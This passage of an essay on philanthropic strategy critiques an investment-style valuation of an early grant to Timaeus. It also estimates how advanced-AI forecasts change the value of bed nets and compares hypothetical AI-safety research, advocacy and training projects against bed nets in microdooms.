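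Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats these grants like investments in a company. It credits 20% of Resolution's money, or $32 million, to Timaeus, which is 53 times the $599,700 that Timaeus raised from all its donors in 2023. By this calculation, the $143,000 is "now worth" $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund's whole programme had given away. Manifund (2026) repeats the figure in an appeal for new donations.

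The comparison with companies leaves out dilution. When a company sells new shares, the earlier investors own a smaller part of it. Timaeus raised more money in 2024 and 2025, before the merger. If donors in each year from 2024 to 2026 had bought a fifth of the organisation, the early stake would be worth $3.9 million instead of $7.6 million. The claim that one grant paid for the whole programme holds only if each year's donors bought less than about 12%. The 20% credit is also a guess, and the claim fails if the credit is below about 14%, even without dilution.

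A bigger problem is that the $160 million is the cost of work that Resolution hasn't done yet. If that work achieves nothing, the early grant will have helped to waste more money. A share price at least reflects what investors expect to earn, whereas Coefficient Giving will earn nothing from Resolution.

The later donors' opinions weren't independent of the first grant either. Manifund says that public comments by two of its grant-givers probably helped Timaeus raise money from its next funder, which gave $455,000 a few months later. That funder might also have paid for the launch if Manifund hadn't. The founder of Timaeus makes the more modest and believable claim that the early money let the work start months sooner.

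The measure would also rank other grants strangely. Manifund's appeal lists $190,000 for a set of 3,600 questions that tests whether AI models have dangerous knowledge about weapons and hacking. Researchers who try to remove such knowledge from models now use it as their standard test. A finished set of questions doesn't need to raise $160 million, so by this measure it would be a failure. A campaign that closed down after getting its law passed would also count as a failure.

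The growth of Timaeus is still some evidence that Manifund's people can spot a good team early, but the appeal shows only a selection of the best grants. The evidence would be stronger if Manifund published the same multiple for every grant it made in 2023, including those whose recipients never raised money again.

### Bed nets when AI may arrive soon

Advanced AI could change the value of bed nets as well. Hazem considered three cases for a child whose life a donor saves, using forecasts that AI might match people at most intellectual tasks within a few years:

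| Case | Probability | Share of the gift's value that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI arrives and goes well | 28.5% | 10% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 0.2% | 3.1% |
| Advanced AI hasn't arrived yet | 71.3% | 100% |

The average is 74%, which raises the cost of saving a life from $4,000 to about $5,400. Almost all of the reduction comes from the case where AI goes well. Hazem assumed that AI would soon end poverty and malaria, so the child would have survived without the donor's help.

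That assumption is doubtful. A commenter on *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* (TAI is "transformative AI") pointed out that GiveWell's charities usually help people within a couple of years. A child who dies of malaria next year can't benefit from a cure that arrives in 2033. If AI then makes life longer and better, saving that child is worth more. The commenter would discount that value only by the chance of extinction or global catastrophe, which leaves 99.8% of it on Hazem's probabilities.

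The baseline matters more on this view, but even a 20% chance of an early catastrophe would reduce the value of bed nets by at most a fifth. Either adjustment is small compared with the uncertainty about AI safety projects. Halving the value of bed nets would double those projects' break-even price, from about $3.3 billion to $6.6 billion per basis point.

### Four ways to spend $10 million

Suppose the donor can give the $10 million to any of four hypothetical projects. In all four cases, the risk of catastrophe by 2100 is 20%, and only people now alive count.

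- Research: the founder's team builds its test for hidden abilities. The range runs from 2.3 microdooms, under the Rethink Priorities defaults with equal harm, to 64, which allows only for a 30% chance of equal harm.
- Advocacy: a campaign raises the chance of a safety law by 0.2 to 2 percentage points, after allowing for a backlash. The law would lower the risk by 0.1 to 1 percentage point.
- Training: a programme brings in 5 to 20 researchers whom the field would not otherwise have had. Over five years, each achieves half as much as one of the founder's staff.
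- Health: a charity hands out bed nets and saves a life for $3,000 to $5,500.

The middle column multiplies the typical values, halfway between the ends on a scale of powers of ten:

| Project | Low, in microdooms | Middle | High | Lives saved, middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocacy | 2 | 20 | 200 | 170,000 |
| Research | 2.3 | 12 | 64 | 100,000 |
| Training | 0.6 | 6 | 64 | 50,000 |
| Health | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2,500 |

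(The nets don't change the risk of catastrophe. Their microdooms are the reduction in risk that would save as many lives.)

A donor who looked only at the middle column would fund the campaign. But these estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so the donor should check which rankings would survive if the middle estimate for the leading project were ten times too high:

| Ranking | Leader's advantage | Survives a tenfold error? |
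|---|---|---|
| Advocacy above research | 1.7 times | No |
| Advocacy above training | 3.3 times | No |
| Research above training | 2 times | Only if training is overestimated too |
| Advocacy above health | 66 times | Yes |
| Research above health | 40 times | Yes |
| Training above health | 20 times | Yes |

The estimates for research and training both depend on the value of a researcher's work. If safety research is ten times less useful than the donor thinks, both estimates fall tenfold and research stays ahead. If the donor has overrated only the founder's team, training overtakes research. The donor can therefore choose between the two without knowing how much research lowers the risk. It is enough to know the number and quality of the extra researchers, which people can measure within a few years.

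The comparison also depends on who pays the trainees afterwards. The founder's $10 million includes five years of salaries, while the programme's doesn't. If each new researcher costs another $1 million over five years, the 5 to 20 extra people cost other donors $5 million to $20 million. Counting that money makes training look worse, unless those donors have more money than they can spend on good researchers.

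All three AI projects still rank above bed nets when their middle estimates are cut tenfold, but not when they are cut a hundredfold. Cutting the low estimates tenfold brings research and advocacy roughly level with the nets and puts training well below them. Cutting the estimates this way also doesn't account for possible harm. If the advocacy campaign turned AI safety into a partisan issue and made a good law less likely, bed nets would be the better purchase.
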